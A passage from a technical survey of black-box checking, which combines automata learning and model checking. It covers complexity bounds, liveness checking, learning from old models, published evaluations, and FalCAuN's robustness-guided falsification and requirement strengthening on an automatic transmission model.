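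The bounds for their own procedure depend on whether the system has a fault:

| System | Steps needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| violates the requirement | n³kⁿ + n²vN |
| satisfies the requirement | n³kⁿ + n³k^(N−n+1) + n²vN |

The term n³kⁿ covers learning up to the true size of the system. It is exponential because early hypotheses may satisfy the requirement, and then only equivalence tests can show that they are wrong. The term with k^(N−n+1) covers the final equivalence test, which rules out further states up to N. The last term covers replaying witnesses and shrinks to n²v for safety properties.

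A cautiously large bound N therefore adds much computation only if the system is correct. With 4 inputs, 10 actual states and N = 30, the exponential factor is 4¹⁰, about a million, for finding a fault and 4²¹, about 4.4 trillion, for proving that there is none. Peled and colleagues also analyze a direct search through input sequences without a learned automaton. Its exponent contains the product of N and v, the size of the requirement, so learning removes v from the exponent.

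They call combination locks pathological and show that almost all randomly generated machines are much easier to test. In a random machine, every transition leads to a random state with a random output, so short sequences reach every reachable state and separate any two states. A test of polynomial length therefore exposes a fault. This result probably has little bearing on control loops, whose states change gradually. The slow toy system, whose last state takes 19 consecutive a's to reach, is closer to a lock than to a random machine.

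The answer "no violation" is a proof under these conditions:

- The system is deterministic and the reset works.
- The system behaves like some automaton with at most N states.
- The final hypothesis has passed an equivalence test that is complete for N states.
- The model checker has found no violation in that hypothesis.

The hypothesis is then equivalent to the system, so the model checker's result applies to both. In the toy system with N = 3, the W-method's four runs establish this equivalence and complete the proof that a third consecutive *a* always produces "over".

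N can be smaller than the system's total number of internal states. Peled and colleagues give the example of a telephone switch with millions of lines of code, of which a tester wants to check only call waiting. For that feature, the switch may behave like a much smaller machine, and N is then an estimate of that machine's size. However, the tester cannot confirm the estimate from outside.

A tester without a bound on the system's size can run the procedure for as long as time permits. If it finds no violation of a safety property, either the system is correct or both its size and the length of its shortest violation exceed some value that grows with the time spent. With random equivalence tests, Angluin's guarantee instead limits the probability of drawing a violating input from the sampling distribution to ε, with confidence 1 − δ. The guarantee applies because, once the hypothesis satisfies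 the requirement, every input on which the system violates it also distinguishes the system from the hypothesis.

A reported violation of a safety property needs neither a bound nor an equivalence test, since the system itself has produced the violating run.

### Liveness requirements

A liveness requirement is that something eventually happens, and no finite run can violate it. For example, ◇over means that the toy system eventually outputs "over". The three-state hypothesis violates this requirement if the input is b forever. The model checker returns this run as a lasso, which is a finite beginning (here empty) followed by a loop that repeats forever (here b). The tester cannot replay the whole run because it is infinite.

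If the system has at most N states, a finite replay is enough to check a predicted violation. Peled and colleagues run the beginning once and then the loop N + 1 times. If the system follows the prediction throughout, at least two of the repetitions must have ended in the same state. A deterministic system that returns to the same state under the same inputs will keep repeating the same behavior forever, so the violation is real. For the toy system with N = 3, four b's are enough.

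A bound that is too low now causes false alarms. The copy of the toy system with a hidden counter outputs "over" at its thousandth input, so it satisfies ◇over on every input. But a tester who assumes it has three states runs four b's, sees "ok" each time and wrongly reports a violation. For safety properties, the same mistake can only hide a violation.

According to Pellen and colleagues, Meijer and van de Pol criticized relying on a guessed bound as dangerous if the guess is too low and inefficient if it is too high. They instead have the tester save the system's internal state after each repetition of the loop and compare the saved states. If two are equal, the run can continue forever. In the copy with the counter, the saved states would differ because they include the counter, so there would be no false alarm. Pellen and colleagues object that a system whose states the tester can compare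 is not truly a black box. A simulator may well allow the comparison, but the real-valued state of a control loop seldom returns to exactly the same value. For control loops, adding a deadline is usually more practical, and it turns the requirement into a safety property.

LearnLib's implementation of black-box checking builds on Meijer and van de Pol's work and accepts requirements in LTL. It can check the safety part of a requirement first, because a violation of that part is a finite run that the tester can replay directly. It then needs lassos only for the rest of the requirement. When there are several requirements, the user can set the tool either to try to refute all of them on the current hypothesis before refining it, or to refine the hypothesis at the first spurious witness.

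### Starting from an old model

Engineers often have a model of an earlier version of the system. In *Adaptive Model Checking*, Groce, Peled and Yannakakis (2006) start from that model. They first model-check it and replay any witness on the new system. If the witness is spurious, they use it and the old model to set up the initial table for L*. The rows are input sequences that reached each state of the old model and the prefixes of the spurious witness. The columns are sequences that separated the old model's states. L* fills the cells by running the new system, so a mistake in the old model can waste runs but cannot put wrong outputs in the table.

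If the old model is still correct, L* can learn the right automaton from either the rows or the columns alone, without an equivalence test. In the toy system, starting with the rows a and aa makes the table inconsistent, so L* adds the suffix aa and arrives at the three-state machine without a search for the distinguishing input aaa.

How much the old model helps depends on what has changed. The seeded table quickly exposes a transition that has disappeared or now leads to a different known state. New states are harder to detect because the old separating sequences may not distinguish them. The worst case that Groce and colleagues describe is a system that works exactly as before but now requires a security code first, so none of the old access sequences reaches its former state.

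The experiments used two models of a cache protocol, requirements that the system violated, and old models that had been deliberately altered. The table compares learning from scratch with learning from both old rows and old columns. The length of a witness is its number of inputs.

| Model | Requirement | Time from scratch | Time from old model | Witness length from scratch | Witness length from old model |
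|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 states | first | 1,234 s | 195 s | 90 | 211 |
| 529 states | second | 934 s | 198 s | 113 | 539 |
| 136 states | first | 913 s | 7 s | 25 | 114 |
| 136 states | second | 13,917 s | 7 s | 118 | 142 |

Groce and colleagues summarize learning from scratch as 2.2 to 100 times slower, but their timings range from about 1.2 times slower, in one test that used only the old columns, to almost 2,000 times slower, in the last row above. All the timings come from a single protocol, so the size of the gain on other systems is uncertain.

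Learning from scratch found shorter witnesses in all four cases, because it checks small hypotheses first and can stop at a fault that needs only a few states. Groce and colleagues therefore recommend learning from scratch when a short violation is likely, and starting from the old model when the change is simple. A retrained neural controller may not fit either case well, since retraining can alter the network's response in every state.

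### How quickly the method finds faults

The 1999 procedure model-checks every hypothesis, but in most applications testers have checked only the final one. Until recently there was little evidence on how much this difference matters. Pellen and colleagues cite a result by Meinke and Sindhu for one elevator system, where finding a fault with black-box checking took 0.003 to 7 percent of the time needed to learn the full model.

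In their own evaluation, Pellen and colleagues compared black-box checking with a baseline that learns the complete model before checking the requirements. They used 77 Mealy machines that earlier projects had learned from real protocol implementations and embedded controllers. The requirements are all safety properties, and the systems violate them in 310 cases. Both methods used L# and the same randomized equivalence test, and each experiment ran with 50 random seeds.

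All of these are discrete systems without continuous dynamics or neural networks. To save time, the experiments simulated them from the stored models instead of running the original software. Learning a model of an SSH server took two days on the real implementation and about 40 seconds in simulation. Pellen and colleagues estimate that the whole evaluation, which ran for six days, would have taken decades on real systems.

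The last two columns below show how many queries black-box checking needed to find a violation, as a percentage of the baseline's. They cover only the 118 violations in models that the baseline learned completely.

| Systems | Models | Mean number of states | Violations | Mean share of baseline queries | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth Low Energy devices | 8 | 7.6 | 1 | 12% | 12% |
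| SSH servers, older versions | 3 | 42 | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| SSH servers, newer versions | 3 | 33.7 | 11 | 3% | 12% |
| DTLS clients (encrypted datagrams) | 16 | 84.6 | 66 | 2% | 19% |
| DTLS servers | 17 | 90.7 | 44 | 5% | 53% |
| RERS 2019 industrial programs | 30 | 432.7 | 182 | 3% | 7% |

Over all 118 violations, the average share was 3 percent. Black-box checking needed 4,047 queries on average and the baseline 251,733. The gap would probably be wider on a real system, because the experimenters stopped the baseline as soon as its hypothesis matched the stored model. A tester without that model would have to run a long final equivalence test before stopping, which took about half of the two days for the SSH server.

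The baseline also lacked a runtime monitor, so the 3 percent reflects two differences. Pellen and colleagues repeated the black-box checking experiments without the monitor and found the same violations. With the monitor, the number of queries per violation fell on average to 79 percent of the number without it, but the total over all violations fell only to 98 percent. The monitor mainly speeds up the discovery of violations that take few queries to find anyway, so most of the gain over the baseline must come from checking the intermediate hypotheses. For some violations, the monitor increased the number of queries by up to 25 percent. Once the monitor has reported a violation, the model checker drops the violated requirement, and the learner no longer receives spurious witnesses from it.

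Black-box checking saves few queries when there is no violation to find. For 43 fully learned models that satisfied at least one requirement, it needed 92 percent of the baseline's queries to finish, and in one case 117 percent. This fits the complexity bounds, in which the final equivalence test is the largest term for a correct system.

The RERS programs come from a 2019 verification challenge and are based on controller software from ASML. Many were too large to learn completely, but black-box checking still found 96 percent of their violations. This figure seems to count a violation as found if a run with any of the 50 seeds found it. A run with a single seed found 278 of the 310 violations on average, and all the misses were in the RERS programs, so it found about 150 of their 182 violations, or 82 percent. A preprint of the same study, *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for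 Fast Bug Detection* by Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), gave slightly different headline figures of 3.4 and 94 percent. The RERS requirements are less natural than the others because the challenge's organizers generated them automatically from the programs, whereas the protocol requirements come from published standards.

Small hypotheses were usually enough to find violations. When black-box checking found one, the hypothesis had 17 states on average, while the systems had 210. In one RERS program with 3,966 states, hypotheses with about 14 states revealed violations of 5 of the 17 requirements.

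Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with model-based testing, which derives its tests from a model of the intended behaviour, here the requirements. Their tester chose inputs at random but avoided repeating an input after the same sequence. They selected 48 violations that black-box checking had found with low or moderate effort and allowed the model-based tester ten times as many tests as black-box checking had needed queries. The model-based tester found 32 of the 48, but only 17 with every seed, while black-box checking found all 48 with every seed.

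The requirements probably give a tester too little guidance. A requirement may specify that a certain response must follow a request, while the system responds only after several other steps that the requirement omits. A learned hypothesis contains those steps. More systematic tests from the W-method's family did no better in preliminary experiments, because they start from states of the requirement automaton, which correspond poorly to states of the system.

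For the 32 violations that both methods found, the comparison depends on whether inputs or runs are counted. Black-box checking used fewer inputs in every case, averaging 1,212 against 127,137 for model-based testing. It also used fewer runs on average, 216 against 1,358. For some violations, however, it needed many times more runs than model-based testing, and the ratio of its runs to those of model-based testing, calculated for each violation and then averaged, is almost nine to one. Model-based testing made much longer runs, of about 94 inputs each compared with 6. If simulation time grows with the length of a run, black-box checking has a clear advantage on these systems, but if most of the time goes into starting each run, random testing can be faster for shallow faults.

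## Control loops with continuous signals and robustness-guided testing

The systems in Pellen and colleagues' evaluation all have finite sets of inputs and outputs. A control loop takes and returns real numbers, so L*'s table would need infinitely many rows and columns. Waga's 2020 method translates the learner's symbols into real-valued inputs for the simulator and translates the outputs back into symbols, so the learner works with only a few symbols. The method also changes the equivalence test to favour inputs that bring the system close to violating the requirement. FalCAuN, the tool from the 2021 competition, implements both ideas.

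### Input and output mappers

The input mapper I assigns to each symbol of the input alphabet Σ one fixed value for every input signal. The output mapper O takes the values of the output signals at one time step and returns the atomic propositions that hold there. With the two mappers, a membership query has three steps:

1. Replace each symbol in the queried sequence with its real-valued input. This gives an input signal.
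2. Simulate the system on that signal and record the outputs at a fixed sampling interval.
3. Apply the output mapper to the recorded values, one time step at a time.

Seen from outside the mappers, a deterministic simulator behaves like a Mealy machine, although it may have infinitely many states.

Waga tested the method on a Simulink model of an automatic transmission with a conventional controller. The inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. The outputs are the speed, the engine's revolutions and the gear. The input alphabet has four symbols, one for each combination of throttle 0 or 100 with brake 0 or 325, and every test sequence has 30 symbols. An example command in FalCAuN's documentation uses the same length, with one time unit per step.

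For the output mapper, the user lists thresholds for each signal. FalCAuN's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Falsification of CPS via Automata Learning*, gives an example with thresholds 10 and 40 for one signal and 0, 50 and 100 for another. These divide the first signal into three ranges and the second into four, which makes a grid of 12 cells. The learner receives only the cell the outputs are in, not their position within it. In the toy system, the single threshold 80 separates the ranges "ok" and "over".

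Waga chooses the coarsest grid that still determines whether each inequality in the requirements holds. Each inequality, such as v < 80, then corresponds to a proposition or a combination of propositions, while the temporal operators stay the same. This turns a discrete-time STL formula into an LTL formula that an ordinary model checker can handle.

Each inequality in FalCAuN compares one signal with a constant. The cruise controller's requirement, that the distance be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed, involves two signals. FalCAuN's current version can handle this with signal mappers, which derive new signals from the system's existing ones. If the user defines a new signal as the distance minus 1.4 times the speed, the requirement is that this signal be at least 10.

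Both mappers are stateless, so a symbol always stands for the same value, whatever came before it. Waga chose this for simplicity. A mapper with memory could offer symbols such as "raise the throttle by 10", which would reach more throttle values with the same number of symbols.

### What the mappers lose

Black-box checking cannot find a violation that needs an input value between those the input mapper offers. Suppose the toy system accepts any increase in speed from 0 to 30 per step, but the mapper offers only the increase of 30 (input a) and the reset (input b). The requirement is that the speed never lies between 40 and 50. Through the mapper, the only possible speeds are 0, 30, 60 and 90, so even the exact Mealy machine satisfies the requirement, although two increases of 22 would violate it by bringing the speed to 44.

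Waga acknowledges that Breach, which searches over floating-point inputs, may be able to falsify requirements that FalCAuN cannot. The user can add symbols, but the number of queries and tests then rises quickly. Five levels each for throttle and brake make 25 symbols instead of 4. The leading term in the number of membership queries for TTT and L# is proportional to alphabet size, so it grows about sixfold. The W-method with two extra states would have 15,625 full-length middle parts instead of 64. In 2020 Waga left the choice of a good alphabet to future work, and Waga's 2024 poster about the tool, *FalCAuN*, still lists support for numeric inputs as a future direction. The proposed approach is to use symbolic automata, whose transitions carry conditions on numbers instead of single symbols.

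Sampling can hide a violation that occurs between two samples, and it can also produce a false one. If speed must exceed 80 at some point in the first ten seconds, a peak of 82 between two samples in that period satisfies the requirement. But the tool reports a violation if all the sampled speeds in that period are 80 or lower. FalCAuN's replay of the witness cannot catch this mistake because it uses the same samples.

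A shorter sampling interval reduces these errors but makes the automaton larger. If the tester samples the original toy system twice as often, each a adds 15 instead of 30. A violation then takes six a's instead of three, and the Mealy machine needs six states instead of three.

### Robustness of a finite signal

The rules for robustness given earlier apply to infinite signals, but every simulation ends. For a finite signal w, Waga therefore uses an interval that covers every way the signal could continue:

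[ inf ρ(φ, w·w′, 0), sup ρ(φ, w·w′, 0) ]

Here w·w′ is w followed by an infinite signal w′, and the infimum and supremum range over all such w′, including signals that the system could never produce. For the original toy system and the requirement □(v < 80), the input aaa gives these intervals:

| Speeds so far | Interval for □(v < 80) |
|---|---|
| 30 | [−∞, 50] |
| 30, 60 | [−∞, 20] |
| 30, 60, 90 | [−∞, −10] |

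The lower end is always −∞ because the speed could become arbitrarily high later, so it cannot guide a search. The upper end is the robustness if nothing worse happens after the signal ends. It falls as the run approaches a violation. Once it is negative, no continuation can satisfy the requirement, and the finite run is a witness to the violation. A search for violations should therefore minimize the upper end.

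This choice also matches LTSmin, the model checker that FalCAuN uses, which counts a finite run as a violation only if no continuation satisfies the formula. Waga introduced this version of robustness because the existing ones did not agree with that rule, and says its novelty is limited.

The length of the signal matters for requirements with deadlines. For example, ◇[0,10)(v > 50) requires the speed to exceed 50 in at least one of the first ten steps. If a signal contains only the speeds 30 and 40, its robustness interval is [−10, +∞], because a later speed could be arbitrarily high. The upper end stays infinite until all ten steps have passed, so a shorter simulation can neither show a violation nor guide the search towards one. According to the README, users who see the message "infinite robustness" should make the signal as long as the formula's time window.

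The definition ranges over infinitely many continuations, so it does not give a way to compute the interval. FalCAuN computes a slightly different interval by recursion on the formula. It assigns [−∞, +∞] to an inequality at a step beyond the end of the signal, then applies the usual rules to the lower and upper ends separately, with negation swapping the two. Waga proves that the result always contains the true interval. A negative upper end is therefore still proof of a violation, but the computed upper end can be too high. For example, no speed satisfies the formula X(v < 40 ∧ v > 60), and the best case is a speed of 50, which misses each inequality by 10. After one step, the true upper end is −10, but the recursion returns +∞ because it treats the two inequalities as if they could refer to different speeds. Simulating one more step removes this error.

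### The guided equivalence test

Random equivalence tests rarely find distinguishing inputs that make up a tiny part of the input space. Waga's test replaces blind sampling with a search that minimizes robustness:

1. Generate a population of random input sequences.
2. Run the system on each sequence and compare its outputs, after the output mapper, with those of the hypothesis. If they differ on any sequence, return it as a distinguishing input.
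3. Otherwise, use the sequences with the lowest robustness to create a new population, and go back to step 2.
4. When the time runs out, report that the test found no difference.

The tool computes the robustness values from the runs in step 2, so it needs no extra simulations. The next equivalence test can also start from the last population instead of a random one.

The equivalence test searches for differences between the system and the hypothesis, whereas robustness measures only how close the system is to violating φ. Robustness can still guide the test because black-box checking starts it only after the model checker has found that the hypothesis satisfies φ. Any input on which the system, seen through the mappers, violates φ therefore also distinguishes the system from the hypothesis.

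The converse is false, since many distinguishing inputs have nothing to do with the requirement. The search still returns any it finds, because step 2 checks for any difference. Waga expects such differences to be more common among inputs with low robustness, but offers this as a heuristic, without proof. If the system satisfies φ, the argument gives no reason to expect a difference, and the hypothesis may remain badly wrong about ordinary inputs that are far from violating φ.

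Waga tried two ways of creating the next population. One was hill climbing, in which each sequence produces 60 children, each a copy with a random symbol placed at one random position. The five children with the lowest robustness form the next population. Hill climbing is simple but can get stuck at a local optimum, where no single change lowers the robustness even though a sequence with much lower robustness exists.

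The genetic algorithm keeps a population of 150 sequences. To select each parent, it draws a few sequences at random and takes the one with the lowest robustness (tournament selection). Two parents produce children by uniform crossover, in which each position comes from one parent or the other at random. The crossover probability is 0.5. Mutation then replaces symbols at random with probability 0.01. If this probability applies to each position separately, as is usual, mutation leaves about three quarters of the 30-symbol sequences unchanged. The larger population and the crossover make the whole search less likely to get stuck in one place.

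### A worked example

In an even slower version of the toy system, input a adds only 3 to the speed. Everything else, including the requirement □(v < 80), stays the same. A violation takes 27 a's in a row, since 26 give a speed of 78 and 27 give 81. Only one of the 2²⁷ = 134,217,728 possible sequences of 27 inputs consists entirely of a's, so finding it by random sampling takes 21 years on average at five seconds per run. Of the 2³⁰ possible sequences of 30 inputs, 20 contain 27 a's in a row, and the average wait is still eight and a half years.

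As in the earlier slow version, the learner starts with the one-state hypothesis, and the outputs don't show how close a run has come to a violation. Robustness measures this distance. If the longest unbroken series of a's in a sequence has i symbols, the top speed is 3i and the upper end of the robustness interval is 80 − 3i, which is 50 for ten a's, 2 for 26 and −1 for 27.

Many changes to a sequence nevertheless have no effect on its robustness. Take the 30-symbol sequence that consists of ab five times, then ten a's, then ba five times. Its longest series has ten a's, so its robustness is 50. The table shows what happens if one symbol changes:

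| Symbol changed | Positions | Longest series of a's | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b next to the long series | 2 | 12 | 44 |
| an a within the long series | 10 | 5 to 9 | 53 to 65 |
| any other symbol | 18 | 10 | 50 |

The 18 changes without effect form a plateau. Robustness for "always" depends only on the worst moment of the run, so changes to the rest of the sequence do not affect it. The two helpful changes each lengthen the long series of a's by two because they join it to a neighbouring a.

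Hill climbing can cross this plateau easily. A child improves on its parent if it picks one of the 2 useful positions out of 30 and then draws an a. The probability of both is 1 in 30, so at least one of 60 children improves with probability 87 percent. When the long series has reached one end of the sequence, only one useful position is left, and the probability drops to about 63 percent. But the population has five parents with 60 children each, so the probability that at least one child improves is over 99 percent if all five parents are equally far along. If every generation adds at least one a, the search needs no more than 27 generations of 300 runs, or 8,100 runs, which take about 11 hours at five seconds each. Changes on the plateau do no harm and may help later, because they can create another series of a's for the long one to join.

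### Plateaus in real requirements

One of the transmission requirements has the form

□[0,26](v < 90) ∨ □[28,28](v > 55).

To violate the formula, a run must reach a speed of 90 by time 26 and then slow down to 55 or less by time 28. The robustness of an "or" is the larger of its two parts' robustness values. In a run with a top speed of 70 and a speed of 60 at time 28, the first part has robustness 20 and the second has 5, so the formula has 20. A violation requires harder braking near the end, but this lowers only the second part's robustness, so the formula's robustness stays at 20. Harder braking can lower the formula's robustness only once the first part's robustness has fallen below the second's.

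Gears cause wider plateaus in the robustness. Another requirement is that the speed exceeds some threshold, such as 20, in third gear. While the car is in a different gear, the robustness changes almost entirely in jumps, and most small changes to the throttle and brake do not affect it. Waga says that the guided search then behaves much like a random one.

Waga tested how much the guidance helped by running each method ten times on groups of similar requirements for the transmission, with a limit of four hours per group. The table gives the average number of requirements for which each method found a violation. The "random sampling" column is for testing without a learned automaton, which he included to show how hard the requirements are. The other columns are for black-box checking with three different equivalence tests.

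| Requirements | Number | Random sampling | Random test | Hill climbing | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below a limit | 9 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Speed exceeds a limit in third gear | 5 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Speed leaves a given range during a time window | 8 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Speed stays low at first or is high at time 28 | 9 | 0.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
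| Engine revolutions do not drop sharply in one step | 6 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Speed stays below a limit for some time after being low | 12 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| A new gear stays engaged for some time | 12 | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The largest gains come from learning and model checking rather than from robustness. In three groups, random sampling found no violations, while black-box checking with a random equivalence test found all or nearly all of them. The genetic algorithm added at most about one more violation per group, and its main advantage was reliability. In the group where the random test averaged 10.8 out of 12 violations, the spread of the results is consistent with it finding all 12 in nine trials and none in the tenth.

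Guidance can also make testing less effective. For the engine revolutions, hill climbing found only 3.3 of the 6 violations on average, while the unguided random test found all 6 in every trial. Waga concludes that the genetic algorithm is the best of the three, although a random test can be enough for easy requirements and is often faster. For the nine speed limits, the genetic algorithm took 69 minutes on average to find its violations, compared with 11 minutes for the random test. All these results come from one model with a conventional controller, so they may not carry over to neural controllers.

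### Maximizing the output difference directly

An equivalence test could search for inputs that maximize the difference between the system's outputs and the hypothesis's, without using the requirement. In the talk that accompanied the paper, Waga mentions this option and warns that this objective may have more local maxima. The system's output varies continuously while the hypothesis's output jumps from one range to the next, so the difference between them rises and falls even where the hypothesis is right.

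Suppose the output mapper for the slowest toy system divides the speed into ranges of width 20, and the hypothesis always predicts the correct range. The tester measures the distance between the actual speed and the midpoint of the predicted range. As the speed increases in steps of 3, this distance has peaks of 9 at speed 21, 9 at speed 39 and 10 at speed 60. A search that maximizes the distance can stop at any of these peaks, even though the hypothesis is correct at each one. Robustness with respect to □(v < 80) decreases steadily over the same speeds.

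Robustness avoids the problem because the tool computes it only for the real system and uses the hypothesis's outputs only to check for a difference. But a direct comparison would look for errors everywhere, which should help if the tester wants an accurate model rather than just a violation of one requirement. Waga did not test this alternative, and the paper lists a related method, optimization-based conformance testing, as future work.

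### Several requirements at once

Engineers often do not know the exact threshold a requirement should have, so they may want to test many versions of it. An optimization-based tool such as Breach starts from nothing for each version. A learned automaton describes the system and not the requirement, so all the versions can share it. Waga's algorithm works as follows:

1. Learn a first hypothesis.
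2. Model-check the hypothesis against each requirement that is still open. If there is a witness, run it on the system. If the system also violates the requirement, record the witness and close the requirement. If the witness is spurious, refine the hypothesis with it and repeat this step.
3. If step 2 produces no spurious witness, run the guided equivalence test for the open requirements one after another, each time minimizing the robustness of that requirement. As soon as a test finds a difference, refine the hypothesis and return to step 2.
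4. If no test finds a difference, stop and return the recorded witnesses.

The automaton depends partly on the requirements, because the output mapper needs a threshold for every inequality in them. More thresholds create more ranges, so the learner must distinguish states that a coarser mapper would merge.

In one series of experiments, Waga increased the number of requirements from 2 to 18. Black-box checking with the genetic algorithm took about the same time to find all the violations, 3.5 minutes for 2 requirements and 3.2 minutes for 18. Breach's time rose roughly linearly, from 3.1 minutes to 12.5. Once the hypothesis was accurate enough, the model checker often found witnesses for several requirements immediately.

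However, these requirements are very well suited to reuse. Each requires that whenever the speed is below 30, 40 or 50, it stays below 60, 70 or 80 for the next 8 or 10 time units. A single run that goes from below 30 to above 80 within 8 time units violates all 18 of them. Requirements that need different kinds of runs would probably gain less from a shared automaton.

FalCAuN uses existing software for most of these steps. It uses TTT from LearnLib for learning, LTSmin for model checking and the optimization library jMetal for the genetic algorithm. Later versions can also test equivalence with simulated annealing, which is another optimization method, or with the Wp-method. FalCAuN currently supports systems written in Java or Simulink. The 2024 poster lists testing Python classes, particularly neural networks, as a future direction.

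### Size and accuracy of the learned machines

The final automata in the 2020 experiments averaged between about 20 and about 1,900 states, depending on the requirements and the equivalence test. Size seems to depend mainly on how long the search runs. For the gear requirements, the tool found all 12 violations within two minutes on average, and the automata had 20 to 24 states. With 18 requirements of the kind just described, it again found every violation, and the automata had about 40 states. Waga then extended the group to 36 requirements. The tool found no violation of five of them in any trial, so it kept refining the hypothesis, and the automata grew to between 1,700 and 1,900 states.

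A failed optimization-based search gives the tester little information. Black-box checking at least produces a model, which could in principle explain why the tool found no violation, but Waga considers it unrealistic to inspect such large automata by hand.

He also tested whether the automata were accurate enough to reuse for new requirements. He took the ten automata that the genetic algorithm had produced for the group of 36, model-checked each against four requirements not used in the learning, and ran the resulting witnesses on the transmission.

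| New requirement | Witnesses from the automata | Confirmed on the transmission | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| □(v < 90) | 10 | 5 | 1.10 |
| □[0,26](v < 90) ∨ □[28,28](v > 40) | 4 | 0 | 4.19 |
| □[0,26](v < 90) ∨ □[28,28](v > 50) | 10 | 0 | 3.80 |
| □[0,26](v < 90) ∨ □[28,28](v > 60) | 10 | 0 | 3.24 |

The system confirmed only 5 of the 34 witnesses, all 5 for the simplest requirement. According to the talk, direct reuse does not work. But the mean robustness is small compared with the thresholds of 40 to 90, so the spurious witnesses came close to violating the requirements. Waga concludes that the automata are rough approximations of the transmission. The test also used only thresholds that the output mapper already contained. The automata could not have been checked against a limit of 85, because they do not distinguish 84 from 86.

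A tester who wants to reuse an automaton should therefore keep refining it with the spurious witnesses. Waga hopes that a few such corrections would be enough to find a real violation. He left this to future work, along with the use of adaptive model checking for families of similar systems.

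## Using the requirement to save simulations

The guided equivalence test makes each search more likely to succeed, but every search still runs many inputs through the simulator. Shijubo and colleagues try to avoid some of these searches. Model checking uses no simulations and is fast because the learned automata are small. If the model checker could produce an input to try even when the hypothesis satisfies the requirement, fewer equivalence tests would be needed.

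### Checking a stronger requirement

Write φ for the requirement and ψ for a stronger one, which means that every sequence satisfying ψ also satisfies φ. A hypothesis that satisfies φ may still violate ψ. Whenever the hypothesis passes the check against φ, the enhanced procedure therefore continues as follows:

1. Check the hypothesis against ψ. If it satisfies ψ as well, run an equivalence test.
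2. If it violates ψ, run the witness on the system.
3. If the system's outputs differ from the predicted ones, refine the hypothesis with the witness and start again with φ.
4. If the system reproduces the predicted run, it violates ψ too. Discard ψ, and use a weaker formula in later rounds.

Trying one ψ takes at most one simulation, whereas one generation of Waga's genetic algorithm uses 150. The method cannot cause false alarms, because the tool reports only violations of φ.

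The slow toy system shows how this helps. Input a adds 4 to the speed, and the output is "ok" below 40, "fast" from 40 to 79 and "over" from 80. Suppose the learner has the ten-state hypothesis, in which the tenth a in a row and all later ones produce "fast". The requirement is that "ok" follows within 15 steps whenever the system outputs "over":

φ = □(¬over ∨ ◇[0,15) ok).

The hypothesis satisfies φ because it never outputs "over". Replacing "or" with "and" gives the stronger formula

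ψ = □(¬over ∧ ◇[0,15) ok),

which requires an "ok" in every stretch of 15 steps. The hypothesis violates ψ on 24 a's in a row, where it predicts nine times "ok" and then 15 times "fast". On the system, the twentieth a produces "over". One simulation has thus found a distinguishing input. Random tests would need about two thousand, even from the fastest known state. Once the learner has added the missing states, the model checker finds that 34 a's in a row violate φ itself.

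### The rewriting rules

Shijubo and colleagues generate the stronger formulas by rewriting φ. These are the main rules:

| Part of φ | Stronger replacement |
|---|---|
| μ ∨ ν | μ ∧ ν |
| ◇[i,j) μ | ◇ with a shorter window inside [i,j), or □[i,j) μ |
| □[i,j) μ | □ with a longer window that contains [i,j) |
| ◇μ | □◇μ, ◇□μ or □μ, in order of increasing strength |
| μ U ν | □μ ∧ □◇ν |

The rules also apply to parts of a larger formula, and negation reverses their direction. The rule for "always" follows from the rule for "eventually" in this way. For example, □[0,2) p becomes □[0,10) p in three steps:

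1. Shortening the window strengthens ◇[0,10) ¬p to ◇[0,2) ¬p.
2. Negation reverses the direction, so ¬◇[0,2) ¬p strengthens to ¬◇[0,10) ¬p.
3. By the definition of "always", these two formulas are □[0,2) p and □[0,10) p.

The rules cannot rewrite some requirements. In □(v < 80), the "always" already covers the whole run and the inequality contains no operator, so the method uses ordinary black-box checking. Shijubo and colleagues suggest changing the thresholds as well, for example to □(v < 60), but have not implemented this. The output mapper would then need more ranges, which would make the automaton larger.

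### How much to strengthen

A formula that is too strong does not help, because the system violates it as well. In the toy example, the rules also allow □(¬over ∧ □[0,15) ok), which forbids every output except "ok". The hypothesis violates this formula on ten a's, with "fast" as the last output, and so does the system. The replay therefore uses a simulation without finding a difference between them. If ψ is too weak, the hypothesis may satisfy it, and the model checker then returns no witness.

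The tool therefore starts with the strongest formulas and moves to weaker ones as the system violates them. It does not try every possible window, because there would be too many. Instead, it repeatedly moves one end of the window halfway towards its original position, so the steps become finer as the formula approaches φ. One of the test requirements for the transmission is

□[0,26](v < 100) ∨ □[28,28](v > 75).

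As with the similar requirement in Waga's tests, a violation requires high speed followed by hard braking. For the second part, the algorithm first extends the window to the whole run, then starts it at 14, 21, 25, 27 and 28. With the widest window, any run that starts slowly and reaches 100 is a violation. To violate the later formulas, the car must also slow down again, within a window that narrows toward time 28. The model checker therefore receives a series of goals, each a little harder than the last.

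### Results on the transmission model

Shijubo and colleagues added the method to FalCAuN and compared the modified version with the original on the automatic transmission, which has a conventional controller. Both versions used the genetic algorithm for equivalence tests, the same four input symbols and one sample per second. Each version ran 50 times on each of five requirements, with a limit of four hours per run. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the version with strengthening and the second is for the original FalCAuN.

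| Requirement | Mean time (minutes) | Mean number of simulations | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Speed stays below 100 up to time 26 or exceeds 75 at time 28 | 19.3 / 26.7 | 6,665 / 9,471 | 0 / 0 |
| 2. If engine revolutions reach 4,770, they exceed 600 one second later | 54.9 / 78.7 | 19,066 / 27,363 | 5 / 13 |
| 3. If revolutions reach 4,775, the car is in fourth gear within two seconds | 16.4 / 17.4 | 6,069 / 6,306 | 1 / 1 |
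| 4. Below third gear, the car stays in first until its speed exceeds 30 | 2.5 / 7.5 | 957 / 2,324 | 0 / 0 |
| 5. Within any three seconds, revolutions fall below 4,000 or speed exceeds 100 | 4.9 / 5.2 | 1,785 / 2,003 | 0 / 0 |

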